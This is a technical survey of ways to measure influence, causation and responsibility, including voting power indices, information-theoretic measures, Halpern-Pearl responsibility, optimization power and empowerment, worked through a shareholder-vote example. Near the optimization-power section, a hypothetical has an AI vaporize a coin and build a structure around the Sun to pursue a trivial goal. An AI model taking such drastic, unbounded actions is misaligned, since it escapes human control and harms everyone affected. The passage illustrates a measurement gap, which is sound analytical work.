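$$P(\text{pass}\mid do(i\ \text{yes})) - P(\text{pass}\mid do(i\ \text{no})) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i} v(S\cup\{i\}) - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i} v(S) = \psi_i.$$

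Unlike the Banzhaf index, the average causal effect applies when votes are not coin flips, and to people without votes. When B and C both copy the adviser's recommendation, motions pass half the time if B votes yes and never if B votes no, so Dahl's difference for B is 1/2. B's average causal effect is only 1/4, because C still copies the adviser when someone forces B's vote. The adviser's own effect is 1/2. The measure also covers the managers who left the profits out of their report. If B and C would each vote to close the factory with probability 1/2 after reading the partial report, but never after reading a full one, the omission raises the chance of closure from 0 to 3/8.

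*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* contrasts Dahl's definition with a stricter one, in which influence is the ability to restrict outcomes. A can rule out a pass by voting no, but B has no influence in this sense because the motion might pass or fail whichever way B votes. By the average causal effect, B does have influence, because B can make a pass more likely. This seems closer to what most people mean by influence.

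Averaging also fails seriously when positive and negative effects cancel. For example, two people might each control a switch for a lamp that lights exactly when the switches differ. Turning one switch on makes the lamp light if the other switch is off and go dark if it is on. If coin flips set the switches, these effects of +1 and −1 give each person an average causal effect of zero. Effects can't cancel this way under an ordinary voting rule, because an extra yes vote never defeats a motion, so its effect is never negative.

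Dahl and his colleagues happened to rank the senators with a method that avoids the cancellation. They compared senators in pairs, calculated each senator's difference once for bills the other favoured and once for bills the other opposed, and ignored the sign. Applied to the lamp, this gives each switch a score of 1. But the method needs enough data for every combination. The 34 senators formed 561 pairs, and the researchers tabulated only 158 of them for foreign policy. Considering more of the other senators at once would multiply the number of combinations.

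For outcomes with more than two values, the usual extension compares averages, so it misses any change that leaves the average unchanged. If an executive replaces a guaranteed dividend of 0.5 with a coin flip between 0 and 1, the mean dividend stays at 0.5 and the executive's average effect is zero.

### Three times the influence, or eleven

Mutual information can reflect any change in the probabilities of the outcomes, including the executive's gamble, and it works for any number of actions and outcomes. In the shareholder vote, learning A's vote reduces the uncertainty about the result from 0.954 bits to 0.406 on average, so A's vote and the result share 0.549 bits. Learning B's vote reduces it only to 0.906 bits on average, so B scores 0.049, as does C.

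A therefore has 3 times B's influence on the same vote when measured by average causal effect, and 11 times when measured by mutual information. For small effects, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the shift in probability, so an effect 3 times as large gives a score about 9 times as large. The ratio here is 11 because A's effect is too large for this approximation.

The scale matters even more for voters in large electorates. The square-root law gives one voter among a million an average causal effect of about 0.0008, but the mutual information between that voter's choice and the result is only about 0.0000005 bits. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, the average causal effect falls by a factor of 10 and the mutual information by a factor of 100.

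A common cause can inflate mutual information, as it does Dahl's difference. With the adviser, B's vote and the result have 0.311 bits of mutual information, more than six times as much as when everyone votes independently. Most of this comes from the adviser's effect on C. Each of the lamp's switches has a mutual information of 0 with the result, the same score as its average causal effect.

### Two processes that copy each other

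Many influences run back and forth over time, as when two traders react to each other's prices. Researchers often measure such influences with transfer entropy, which is the information that the past of X gives about the present of Y beyond what the past of Y already gives:

$$I(X_{\text{past}};\,Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}).$$

Transfer entropy from X to Y conditions on the past of Y, so it excludes what an observer could have predicted from that past alone. It can still fail as a measure of influence, as Ay and Polani (2006) showed with a simple constructed case in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*.

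Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, and let each copy the other's previous value at every step. If X starts at 0 and Y starts at 1, both alternate between 0 and 1. Each process depends completely on the other. But Y's last value is enough to predict its next one, so the past of X adds no information and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.

Suppose instead that the two processes are unconnected, and each switches between 0 and 1 on its own. The sequence of values is the same as before but the influence is different, so no measure that uses only the observed values could give the right answer in both cases.

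Janzing and colleagues conceded that the example is somewhat unfair for this reason, so they added errors that make the two mechanisms distinguishable. Suppose each process copies the other correctly 90% of the time. Each process then has 0.531 bits of influence on the other's next value, and the transfer entropy is 0.211 bits. If the copying improves to 99%, the influence rises to 0.919 bits but the transfer entropy falls to 0.060 bits. Transfer entropy falls because better copying also makes each process easier to predict from its own past.

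*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) likewise argues from simple examples that transfer entropy does not quantify information flow, although it had become the dominant tool for that purpose. Low transfer entropy between a person and an AI system would therefore not show that they have little influence on each other, because they might have become so good at following each other that each one's next move is already predictable.

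### Information flow

Ay and Polani's alternative follows the way hydrologists trace the course of a river. They add a dye that does not occur naturally in the water and look for it downstream. To trace an influence, an analyst sets X at random, independently of everything that normally determines it, and measures how much information the outcome then carries about X:

$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_{x}P(x)\sum_{y}P(y\mid do(x))\log_2\frac{P(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}P(x')P(y\mid do(x'))}.$$

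Information flow is mutual information calculated from interventions instead of observations. With the adviser present, the information flow from B's vote to the result is 0.049 bits, while the observed mutual information is 0.311 bits. The information flow is 1 bit for the two processes that copy each other and 0 for the two that switch independently.

An analyst can also hold other variables fixed while measuring the flow. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a lamp lights only when its two switches differ, and a single coin flip sets both switches. The switches always match, so the lamp never lights and the flow from the coin to the lamp is 0 bits. If someone fixes one switch, the coin still controls the other, and the flow rises to 1 bit. Information flow differs from the flow of water in this respect, since blocking one of a river's two channels could not increase the flow at its mouth.

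Different choices of what to hold fixed can give very different scores. The score can also depend on who copies whom, even when the voting rule and the observed votes are the same. Suppose B and C always vote alike, and an analyst measures B's influence while holding the votes of A and C fixed. If C copies B, B can still vote either way when C's vote is fixed, and the flow is 0.25 bits. If B copies C, fixing C's vote also fixes B's, so B's vote cannot carry any information and the flow is 0.

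Janzing and colleagues consider this a defect, because the strength of the link from B's vote to the motion should not depend on why B votes as it does. That is reasonable for a single link, but I(X → Y) with nothing held fixed may be more useful for scoring an agent. It gives B 0.311 bits if C copies B and 0.049 bits if B copies C, which fits the fact that a shareholder whom others follow has more influence than one who follows others.

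### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues draw causes as a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. They started from five postulates about what a measure of an arrow's strength should do.

- **P0.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without them must still be compatible with the observed probabilities.
- **P1.** If X affects Y and no other variables are involved, the strength of the arrow equals the mutual information between X and Y.
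- **P2.** The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
- **P3.** The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- **P4.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

The average causal effect violates P0 in the lamp example because it assigns zero strength to an arrow without which the diagram cannot explain the lamp. Transfer entropy violates both P1 and P2 when two processes copy each other. Information flow with other variables held fixed violates P2, as the case of B and C shows. Janzing and colleagues accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their list.

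Their own measure treats each arrow as a wire. The analyst cuts the wire from X to Y and feeds the loose end with random values, which occur as often as the values of X normally do but have no connection to the actual X. Everything else stays the same. If P is the original joint distribution and P_cut is the distribution after the cut, the strength of the arrow is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y}=\sum P\,\log_2\frac{P}{P_{\text{cut}}},$$

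where the sum runs over all combinations of values. This quantity, the relative entropy, is 0 if the cut makes no difference and grows as the original behaviour becomes harder to reproduce without the wire. For a vaccine, cutting the arrow from people's decision to get vaccinated to their infection amounts to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

To score B, the analyst replaces B's vote in the count with an unrelated coin flip. This makes no difference if A votes no or C votes yes. In the remaining quarter of cases, the outcome always matches B's vote in the original count, but only half the time with the coin flip. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 1 to 1/2 is 1 bit, so B's strength is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits. The same reasoning gives C 0.25 bits and A 0.75 bits.

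With independent fair votes, arrow strength in bits therefore equals the Banzhaf index, and A again has 3 times B's influence. Mutual information gave a ratio of 11 because it measures how much B's vote tells someone who doesn't know the other votes. When causes are independent, arrow strength equals the mutual information for someone who already knows the other votes, and B's vote gives that person a full bit whenever it is pivotal.

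Arrow strength can still detect influence when votes are correlated. If B and C always vote alike, an observer who knows C's vote learns nothing from B's, so the conditional mutual information is 0. But the arrow from B has a strength of 0.25 bits, because in a quarter of cases A votes yes while B and C vote no, and the motion fails but would pass half the time if B's vote alone were replaced with a random one. For the lamp, the arrow from each switch has a strength of 1 bit.

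These strengths are not shares of the outcome, because they need not add up to the joint strength, which is how much the distribution changes when all the arrows are cut at once. The three shareholders' strengths sum to 1.25 bits, but their joint strength is 0.954 bits, the entropy of the result. The sum can also be less than the joint strength when there are surplus causes and cutting any one arrow changes nothing. When B and C copy the adviser's coin flip, the two arrows from the adviser have a joint strength of 2 bits, even though the adviser made only one binary choice.

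### Crediting an agent only with what it adds

If a late train A delays train B, and B then delays train C, it seems wrong to blame B for all of C's delay. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, developed a measure that separates the delay B adds from the delay it passes on. They compare C's delay with what it would have been if B had added no delay of its own. An ordinary intervention would make B arrive on time, which also removes the delay B inherited from A.

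The measure requires an equation for each variable with two kinds of input, the variable's direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise term stands for whatever the variable adds itself. By substituting the equations into each other, the analyst can write the outcome as a function of the noise terms alone. The intrinsic contribution of a variable is then the amount by which learning its noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given the noise terms that the analyst already knows:

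$$H(Y\mid N_T) - H(Y\mid N_j, N_T).$$

Here N_j is the variable's own noise term and N_T is the set of terms already known.

Suppose a human flips a fair coin to choose between two instructions, and an AI system carries out the chosen instruction 90% of the time. The result has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the human's instruction leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the result, the entropy of a 90:10 chance. The human therefore contributes 0.531 bits, and the AI's deviation contributes the other 0.469.

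If the order is reversed, the AI contributes 0 bits, because learning only whether it will deviate doesn't help predict the result when both instructions are equally likely. Learning the instruction then determines the result, so the human contributes the full 1 bit.

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues regard this dependence on order as arbitrary, so they average over all orderings, with the same weights that Shapley and Shubik used for voters. The human then gets 0.766 bits and the AI 0.234. They keep the unaveraged version only where the diagram allows a single order, as in a process that unfolds step by step. An instruction comes before its execution, so there is a case for using the split of 0.531 and 0.469 here. That split is also easier to interpret, since 0.531 bits is how much someone could learn about the result from the instruction alone.

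An error rate of 10% gives the AI almost half the credit because uncertainty is measured in bits, and even a small chance of error adds a lot of entropy to an otherwise certain result. The measure also works with variance, which gives the human 64% of the credit and the AI 36% when the human is counted first.

A more troubling problem is that the averaged score depends on details no record of behaviour can reveal. The AI might reverse the instruction 10% of the time, or it might follow the instruction 80% of the time and otherwise flip a coin, which gives the instructed result half the time. Both systems produce the instructed result 90% of the time, and their logs would look the same. But in the second system, the AI's noise term alone determines the result 20% of the time, which changes the averaged scores to 0.666 for the human and 0.334 for the AI.

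Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues defend this kind of dependence with an example from encryption. Combining a text with a random secret key can produce a code that has no statistical relation to the text for anyone without the key, even though the text contributed to the code, as a key holder can confirm. This is persuasive for encryption, where someone knows the mechanism, but less helpful for an AI system whose internal workings nobody understands well enough to write down the equation.

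For the shareholders, each vote is a separate noise term, and the averaged contributions sum to the entropy of the result. A contributes 0.651 bits, and B and C contribute 0.151 bits each.

| | A | B | C | A's score ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 11 |
| Arrow strength (bits) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
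| Intrinsic contribution (bits) | 0.651 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 4.3 |

The differences grow when B and C copy the adviser and add nothing of their own. Their intrinsic contributions fall to 0, and the adviser and A get 0.406 bits each. This fits the intuition that the adviser has taken over their influence. But the adviser keeps this credit only if the diagram includes nobody further back. If the adviser was repeating a lobbyist's recommendation, adding the lobbyist to the diagram moves all of the adviser's 0.406 bits to the lobbyist.

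However, someone who copies another person can still do otherwise. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues imagine three authors who write a document in turn, each adding a section before passing it on. The last author adds only one section but has the most influence under ordinary interventions, because they could have rewritten everything. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues also mention a driver who transports a bank's money and could steal it. An analysis of the bank's revenue would include this possibility only if theft happened with significant probability.

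An AI system that always carries out its instructions is in the same position as the driver. Its intrinsic contribution is 0 bits, while the average causal effect of its action on the result is 1, the highest possible. Intrinsic contribution measures exercised influence, and it would stay at 0 until the system first departed from its instructions.

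## Grading influence on an outcome that has already happened

Suppose eleven people vote between Mr. B and Mr. G, and Mr. B wins 11–0. If each voter was equally likely to vote either way, every vote had an average causal effect of about 0.25. The figure would be the same if Mr. B had won 6–5. It measures how much a vote was likely to matter before the election, so it doesn't distinguish a landslide from a result that any one of the winning voters could have reversed.

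The simplest way to judge whether someone caused an outcome is the but-for test: they did if it wouldn't have happened had they acted differently. If Mr. B wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes passes the test. If he wins 11–0, none does, because he would still have won 10–1 if any one voter had switched. The test therefore implies that none of the eleven votes caused the victory, which can't be right.

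### Changing the circumstances

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl get around this by applying the but-for test in altered circumstances. Chockler and Halpern set out their original definition, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both occurred.
2. The analyst can reset some of the other variables so that changing the act would prevent the outcome. With the same resets and the act unchanged, the outcome must still occur, even if the analyst puts any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
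3. The act includes nothing superfluous. Throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause of a broken bottle if the throw alone meets the second condition.

To test whether one vote in the 11–0 election is a cause, the analyst can switch five of the others from Mr. B to Mr. G. The count is then 6–5, and the tested vote decides the election. The same is true for any of the eleven votes, so each is a cause.

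The last part of the second condition deals with cases like Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Billy's throw would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown, but his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the analyst removes Suzy's throw but keeps the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives even though Billy threw, so his throw is not a cause.

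### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn the definition into a score by counting changes. If k is the smallest number of variables that the analyst must change before the outcome depends on the act, the act's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

An act that is not a cause scores 0. Each vote in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before it became decisive. Each winning vote in a 6–5 election scores 1, and each vote in a 1001–0 election scores 1/501.

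If all three shareholders vote yes, A scores 1 because the motion would fail without its vote. B's vote would change the outcome only if C voted no, so B scores 1/2, and C scores 1/2 for the same reason. If C votes no and the others vote yes, B's score rises to 1, although B still votes yes.

| Votes | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | pass | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B yes, C no | pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
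| All no | fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B no, C yes | fail | 1 | 0 or 1/3 | 0 |

B's two possible scores in the last row come from different versions of the definition. A's vote was enough to defeat the motion, and B's vote could only have mattered if A had voted yes and C had voted no. The original definition lets the analyst make both changes at once, which gives B a score of 1/3. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes an equivalent case in which someone loads a gun that nobody fires, while another man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death.

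Halpern and Pearl corrected this by requiring the outcome to stay the same under each of the analyst's changes separately, as well as under all of them together. If only A switches to yes, the motion passes with C's support, so B is no longer a cause of its failure. Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that Halpern has since changed the definition again, so that the analyst holds some variables at their actual values instead of resetting them. Under that version, no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause, but any six votes together are a cause.

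For the rock-throwers, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, but these scores depend on a further restriction. Without it, the analyst can remove Suzy's throw while keeping the fact that Billy's rock missed. The bottle then survives with no other changes, so Suzy scores 1. The restriction excludes this combination, which is impossible if Billy's aim is always accurate. The analyst must then remove Billy's throw as well, which lowers Suzy's score to 1/2. In a model with no variables recording which rock hits, both score 1/2.

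The most natural use of the measure is grading redundancy. Chockler gives the example of a computer system that must eventually grant every request. If it grants one request three times, each grant has a responsibility of 1/3, since any two of them could fail without breaking the rule. A component with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which people's allocations of responsibility qualitatively matched the measure.

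### Blame

Degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows all the facts, but the person acting often did not. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. If the agent considers situations s possible with probabilities P(s), the degree of blame is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\times\,(\text{degree of responsibility in } s).$$

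In Chockler and Halpern's main example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks he has a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fired the live bullet but was certain that his rifle held a blank would have a responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

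Blame can also be measured relative to what the agent should have believed. If a doctor has never heard of a drug's side effects and they kill a patient, the doctor has no blame for the death relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the side effects were well documented, so blame should be measured relative to the beliefs of a doctor who had read about them. Even then, the score isn't a moral verdict because, as Chockler and Halpern point out, it does not include the agent's intentions or whether the alternatives would have been worse.

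Suppose A, B and C each vote yes, believing that the others will vote by flipping fair coins. A's degree of blame for the motion passing is 3/4, the same as its Banzhaf score. B and C each have 3/8, which is higher than their Banzhaf scores of 1/4, because each gets half credit when all three vote yes. A therefore has twice B's blame but three times B's average causal effect.

### Counting sufficient sets

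In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use a test common in legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). In their example, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk, and all three lift it. Two would have been enough, so no walker passes the but-for test. But any two walkers are sufficient to lift the trunk, and each member of such a pair is necessary for the pair to succeed. Each walker therefore passes the NESS test.

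Braham and van Hees argue that causation can come in degrees even though each specific contribution either is a cause or isn't, because a person can make more than one contribution. They measure a person's overall contribution by counting the sufficient sets to which that person's act was necessary. If all three shareholders vote yes, A is necessary to the sufficient sets AB, AC and ABC, while B is necessary only to AB and C only to AC. Their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

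The result changes if the analyst counts only minimal sets, as legal theorists usually do. This excludes ABC, which contains a surplus vote, and the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees prefer to keep the larger sets, so their measure generalises the rescaled Banzhaf index. Unlike that index, their measure depends on what people actually did. For example, if C votes no, A and B each have a share of 1/2 and C has 0.

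Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of counting measures causation itself. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the idea, partly because people routinely ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) raises a more practical objection. It follows the spirit of Braham and van Hees's work on moral responsibility but disputes their use of game theory instead of causal models. The choice matters for Suzy and Billy because they are in identical positions if the analyst lists only who threw.

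### Sharing responsibility among coalitions

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, think Suzy and Billy should be in identical positions. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other. A court would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. They also object to keeping fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, because this compares Suzy's choice with a change in the physics instead of a different choice by another person.

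Their method represents the situation as a game tree, which shows who acts when and what each player knows. It first finds the smallest coalitions that could have prevented the outcome, and then divides responsibility among the players with the Shapley value, the same calculation over orderings as in the Shapley-Shubik index. They define three versions:

- Forward responsibility covers coalitions that could guarantee at the outset that the outcome won't happen.
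- Strategic responsibility covers coalitions that could have guaranteed this at some point in the actual course of events, given what they knew then.
- Causal responsibility covers coalitions that would have prevented the outcome by acting differently, given how everyone else was acting.

If all three shareholders vote yes, either A alone or B and C together could have defeated the motion. Causal responsibility is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, the same as their Shapley-Shubik scores. If only C votes no, either A or B could have defeated the motion alone, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0.

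In this second case, C keeps its 1/6 of the strategic responsibility even though it voted against the motion. This is because in a secret ballot B doesn't know how C is voting, so B can't guarantee a defeat alone, but B and C together can. Baier and colleagues report the same result for elections with any odd number of voters n, where each voter gets 1/n whichever way they voted. A voter who opposed the result had some power to prevent it, but it seems wrong to call that responsibility for what happened.

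The method does better when one person's choice affects another's. In one example, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another. The first helps and the others don't, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third's choice to help would therefore have been enough to save everyone. If the third didn't help, the second and fourth would both have had to. The third therefore gets 2/3 of the causal responsibility, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

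The shares normally sum to 1, so they don't show how close the result was. Each winning voter gets 1/6 after a 6–5 election and 1/11 after an 11–0 election. The second share is smaller only because more people split the total. Baier and colleagues say their scores are for comparing players within one course of events, not for comparing different courses of events.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

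An expected score requires probabilities for what other people will do. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, reject such probabilities when assigning responsibility because they consider other people free to choose. Their game trees treat other people's choices as ambiguity, listing the possibilities without probabilities, and use probabilities only for events such as a random draw.

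They propose four ways to score an agent's past choices, each for an outcome that the analyst considers ethically undesirable:

- **Guaranteed likelihood:** how much the agent raised the lowest probability that the outcome could still have.
- **Worst case:** how much the agent raised the lowest worst-case probability that it could have secured.
- **Risk taken:** the largest amount by which the choice could have raised the outcome's probability, across all the ways others might act.
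- **Negligence:** the risk taken, minus the smallest risk the agent could have taken.

Each measure has a forward-looking counterpart for an agent who has not yet chosen. In a majority vote between a bad option and an acceptable one, both the risk-taken and negligence measures assign full responsibility to everyone who votes for the bad option, however many others do the same, because any one of their votes might have been the deciding one. If one ballot drawn at random from N decides the outcome instead, each vote for the bad option scores 1/N.

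Suppose passing the shareholders' motion would be wrong, and all three vote yes. None of them guaranteed that it would pass, so all score 0 for guaranteed likelihood. Judged by the worst case, A scores 1 and B and C each score 0, because only A could have guaranteed the motion's defeat alone. B and C score 1 as a group, because together they could also have guaranteed its defeat. All three score 1 for risk taken, since each vote might have been decisive.

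| All vote yes | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Share of sufficient sets | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Shapley-based causal responsibility | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk taken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Heitzig and Hiller tested their proposed measures against a list of desirable properties, and none had all of them. Measuring responsibility by the risk an agent took can make the agent fully responsible whatever it does. In their stylised climate example, humanity must decide whether to heat the Earth without knowing whether warming or an ice age is coming, and either choice could be disastrous. Measuring responsibility by negligence, which subtracts the unavoidable risk, avoids this problem but can leave nobody responsible for a bad outcome.

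Risk taken is also a poor measure of influence over what happened. By that measure, someone who aims a gun at a prisoner and pulls the trigger, not knowing the gun is unloaded, is fully responsible for the prisoner's death, even though the prisoner is alive. This may be a reasonable way to judge the shooter, but pulling the trigger had no effect on whether the prisoner survived.

### Variables and computing time

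Degrees of responsibility can validly total more than 1 because they aren't shares, so adding individual scores doesn't give the responsibility of a group. If B and C both copied an adviser who recommended yes, the adviser also scores 1, and the total rises from 2 to 3 only because the model has an extra variable.

The scores also depend on what counts as one change. The shareholder model treats A's 50 votes as a single variable. If every share voted separately and all 100 votes were yes, 49 other votes would have to change before any one vote mattered, so C's single vote would score 1/50 instead of 1/2. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that two closely related models can disagree about causes. He regards this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world. That is reasonable when the models disagree about facts, such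 as whether Billy's rock hit, but it helps less when both are accurate and differ only in how finely they divide the same votes.

Degrees of responsibility are also hard to compute in large models. To find a cause, the analyst must search for changes that make the outcome depend on the act, then check that the outcome still occurs whichever of the other variables are restored to their original values. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility is among the hardest problems in a class with no known efficient general method. According to Chockler, the full calculation is intractable for all but very small systems, but it becomes manageable for real systems if the analyst looks only for causes whose responsibility is above a set threshold.

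Baier and colleagues can check whether a given coalition is responsible in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. But the tree can be very large, with more than a million endpoints when twenty people cast yes-or-no votes, and computing the Shapley value still requires a calculation across many coalitions.

### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a different approach, which needs no list of acts. The analyst ranks the possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and then works out what share of them are at least as good for the agent as the one that occurred. The smaller the share, the higher the score:

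$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as preferred as } x).$$

The probability P describes what would happen without any optimization. If chance alone would produce a result at least this good once in 1,024 attempts, the result scores 10 bits. The least preferred outcome always scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good.

With fair coin flips as the baseline, a motion passes with probability 3/8, so a passed motion scores −log₂(3/8) = 1.415 bits for anyone who wanted it to pass. A, B and C each get this score, and so does D, who has no votes but wanted the motion to pass. The formula measures how surprisingly well things went for someone, so it can't separate influence from luck.

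One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. Alternating between 0 and 1 has only two correct answers, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. Producing an audio file of a pleasant song is much harder but scores less, because far more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to a mind that immediately sees the short program for it. Another commenter noted that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account would have more optimization power than Einstein. This is an objection to using the score to measure intelligence, but a measure of influence should go up when someone gains access to a fortune.

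A third reader questioned whether a high score is good evidence that an optimizer was at work. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

### Repairing the baseline

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several later proposals in a common framework. Each action has a probability distribution over outcomes, and a default distribution describes what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. This makes it possible to score the difference an action makes rather than how good the outcome was.

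One way to do this for the shareholders is to credit each vote only with how much it raised the probability of a pass. A's yes vote doubles that probability from 3/8 to 3/4, so A gets 1 bit. B's yes vote raises it from 3/8 to 1/2, so B gets log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and C gets the same. Forcing D to want something different changes nothing, so D gets 0.

These scores sum to 1.83 bits, more than the 1.415 bits for the outcome, because B and C each get credit for the same improvement. The excess disappears if A, B and C vote one at a time and each gets credit only for what its vote adds to the earlier ones. A then always gets 1 bit, whichever of B and C votes first gets 0.415, and the other gets 0. The drawback is that B's credit depends on whether it voted before C.

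*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a code for outcomes instead of a ranking, and defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in that code. Suppose the code uses 1 bit for a pass and 2 bits for a failure. A's yes vote shortens the expected description by 3/8 of a bit, and B's by 1/8. A has three times B's influence, as with the average causal effect, because the expected length changes in proportion to the probability of a pass. But a code that used 3 bits for a failure would double both scores, so the number of bits means little without an agreed code.

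A better baseline doesn't help when the preferences cover only a small part of what an agent changes. In another reader's example, an AI's only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around the Sun to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because a coin left alone would have avoided heads about half the time. To measure the rest of what the AI did, an analyst would need to partition outcomes by differences the AI doesn't care about.

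## Measuring potential control with empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how many different results an agent could bring about, and how reliably. Unlike optimization power, it doesn't require the analyst to know the agent's preferences. It also doesn't require a record of what the agent did.

Empowerment is meant to be a motive that could guide an animal or robot with no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. Money in the bank and sugar around a bacterium are useful in a similar way, and empowerment measures all these cases on one scale, in bits.

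### Actions as signals

To calculate empowerment, an analyst treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's action is the signal that goes in, and the state of the world some time later is the signal that comes out. Ay and Polani's information flow from an action X to a later state Y depends on p(x), how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes this dependence by using the frequencies that make the flow as large as possible:

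$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(x)} I(X\to Y).$$

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

Suppose an agent can bring about any one of k results with certainty. Its action leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. This entropy is largest when all k results are equally likely, which gives log₂ k bits. Two actions that always lead to the same result count as one.

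In the shareholder vote, the motion always fails if A votes "no" and passes with probability 3/4 if A votes "yes". The channel from A's vote to the result has a capacity of 0.558 bits, as if A could choose reliably among 2^0.558 ≈ 1.47 results. B's "yes" only raises the chance of a pass from 1/4 to 1/2, so B has 0.049 bits, and so does C. If A used its votes on 1,000 motions to send a coded message while the other two kept flipping coins, someone who saw only the results could recover about 558 bits of it, compared with about 49 bits if B were the sender.

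A reaches its maximum by voting yes about 43% of the time. A coded message would use "no" slightly more often because the result of a no vote is certain. The 43% is used only to calculate A's empowerment and doesn't predict how A will vote. A could vote yes on every motion and still have 0.558 bits, because empowerment measures potential influence.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, also distinguish these frequencies from the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment. In a maze without randomness, an agent that followed the frequencies used to calculate a position's score would be equally likely to end up in any cell within reach. An agent seeking empowerment would instead head for positions with high scores.

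### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Most channels have no simple formula for capacity. Analysts usually compute it with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. The algorithm starts with a guess at the frequencies and repeatedly shifts them towards the actions with the most distinctive results. For A's vote, it works like this:

1. Start with "yes" and "no" equally likely. Motions then pass 3/8 of the time and fail 5/8 of the time.
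2. Score each action a by how far the probabilities of its results s differ from this overall mix, P(s), using

$$d(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid do(a))\log_2\frac{P(s\mid do(a))}{P(s)}.$$

   "No" scores log₂(8/5) = 0.678, and "yes" scores ¾ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂(2/5) = 0.420.

3. Average the two scores, weighted by the frequencies. This gives 0.549 bits, the first estimate of the capacity.
4. Multiply each action's frequency by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the frequencies sum to 1. "No" rises to 0.545 and "yes" falls to 0.455.
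5. Return to step 2 with the new frequencies, and stop when the estimate no longer changes.

| Round | Frequency of "yes" | d(no) | d(yes) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.678 | 0.420 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.603 | 0.502 | 0.557 |
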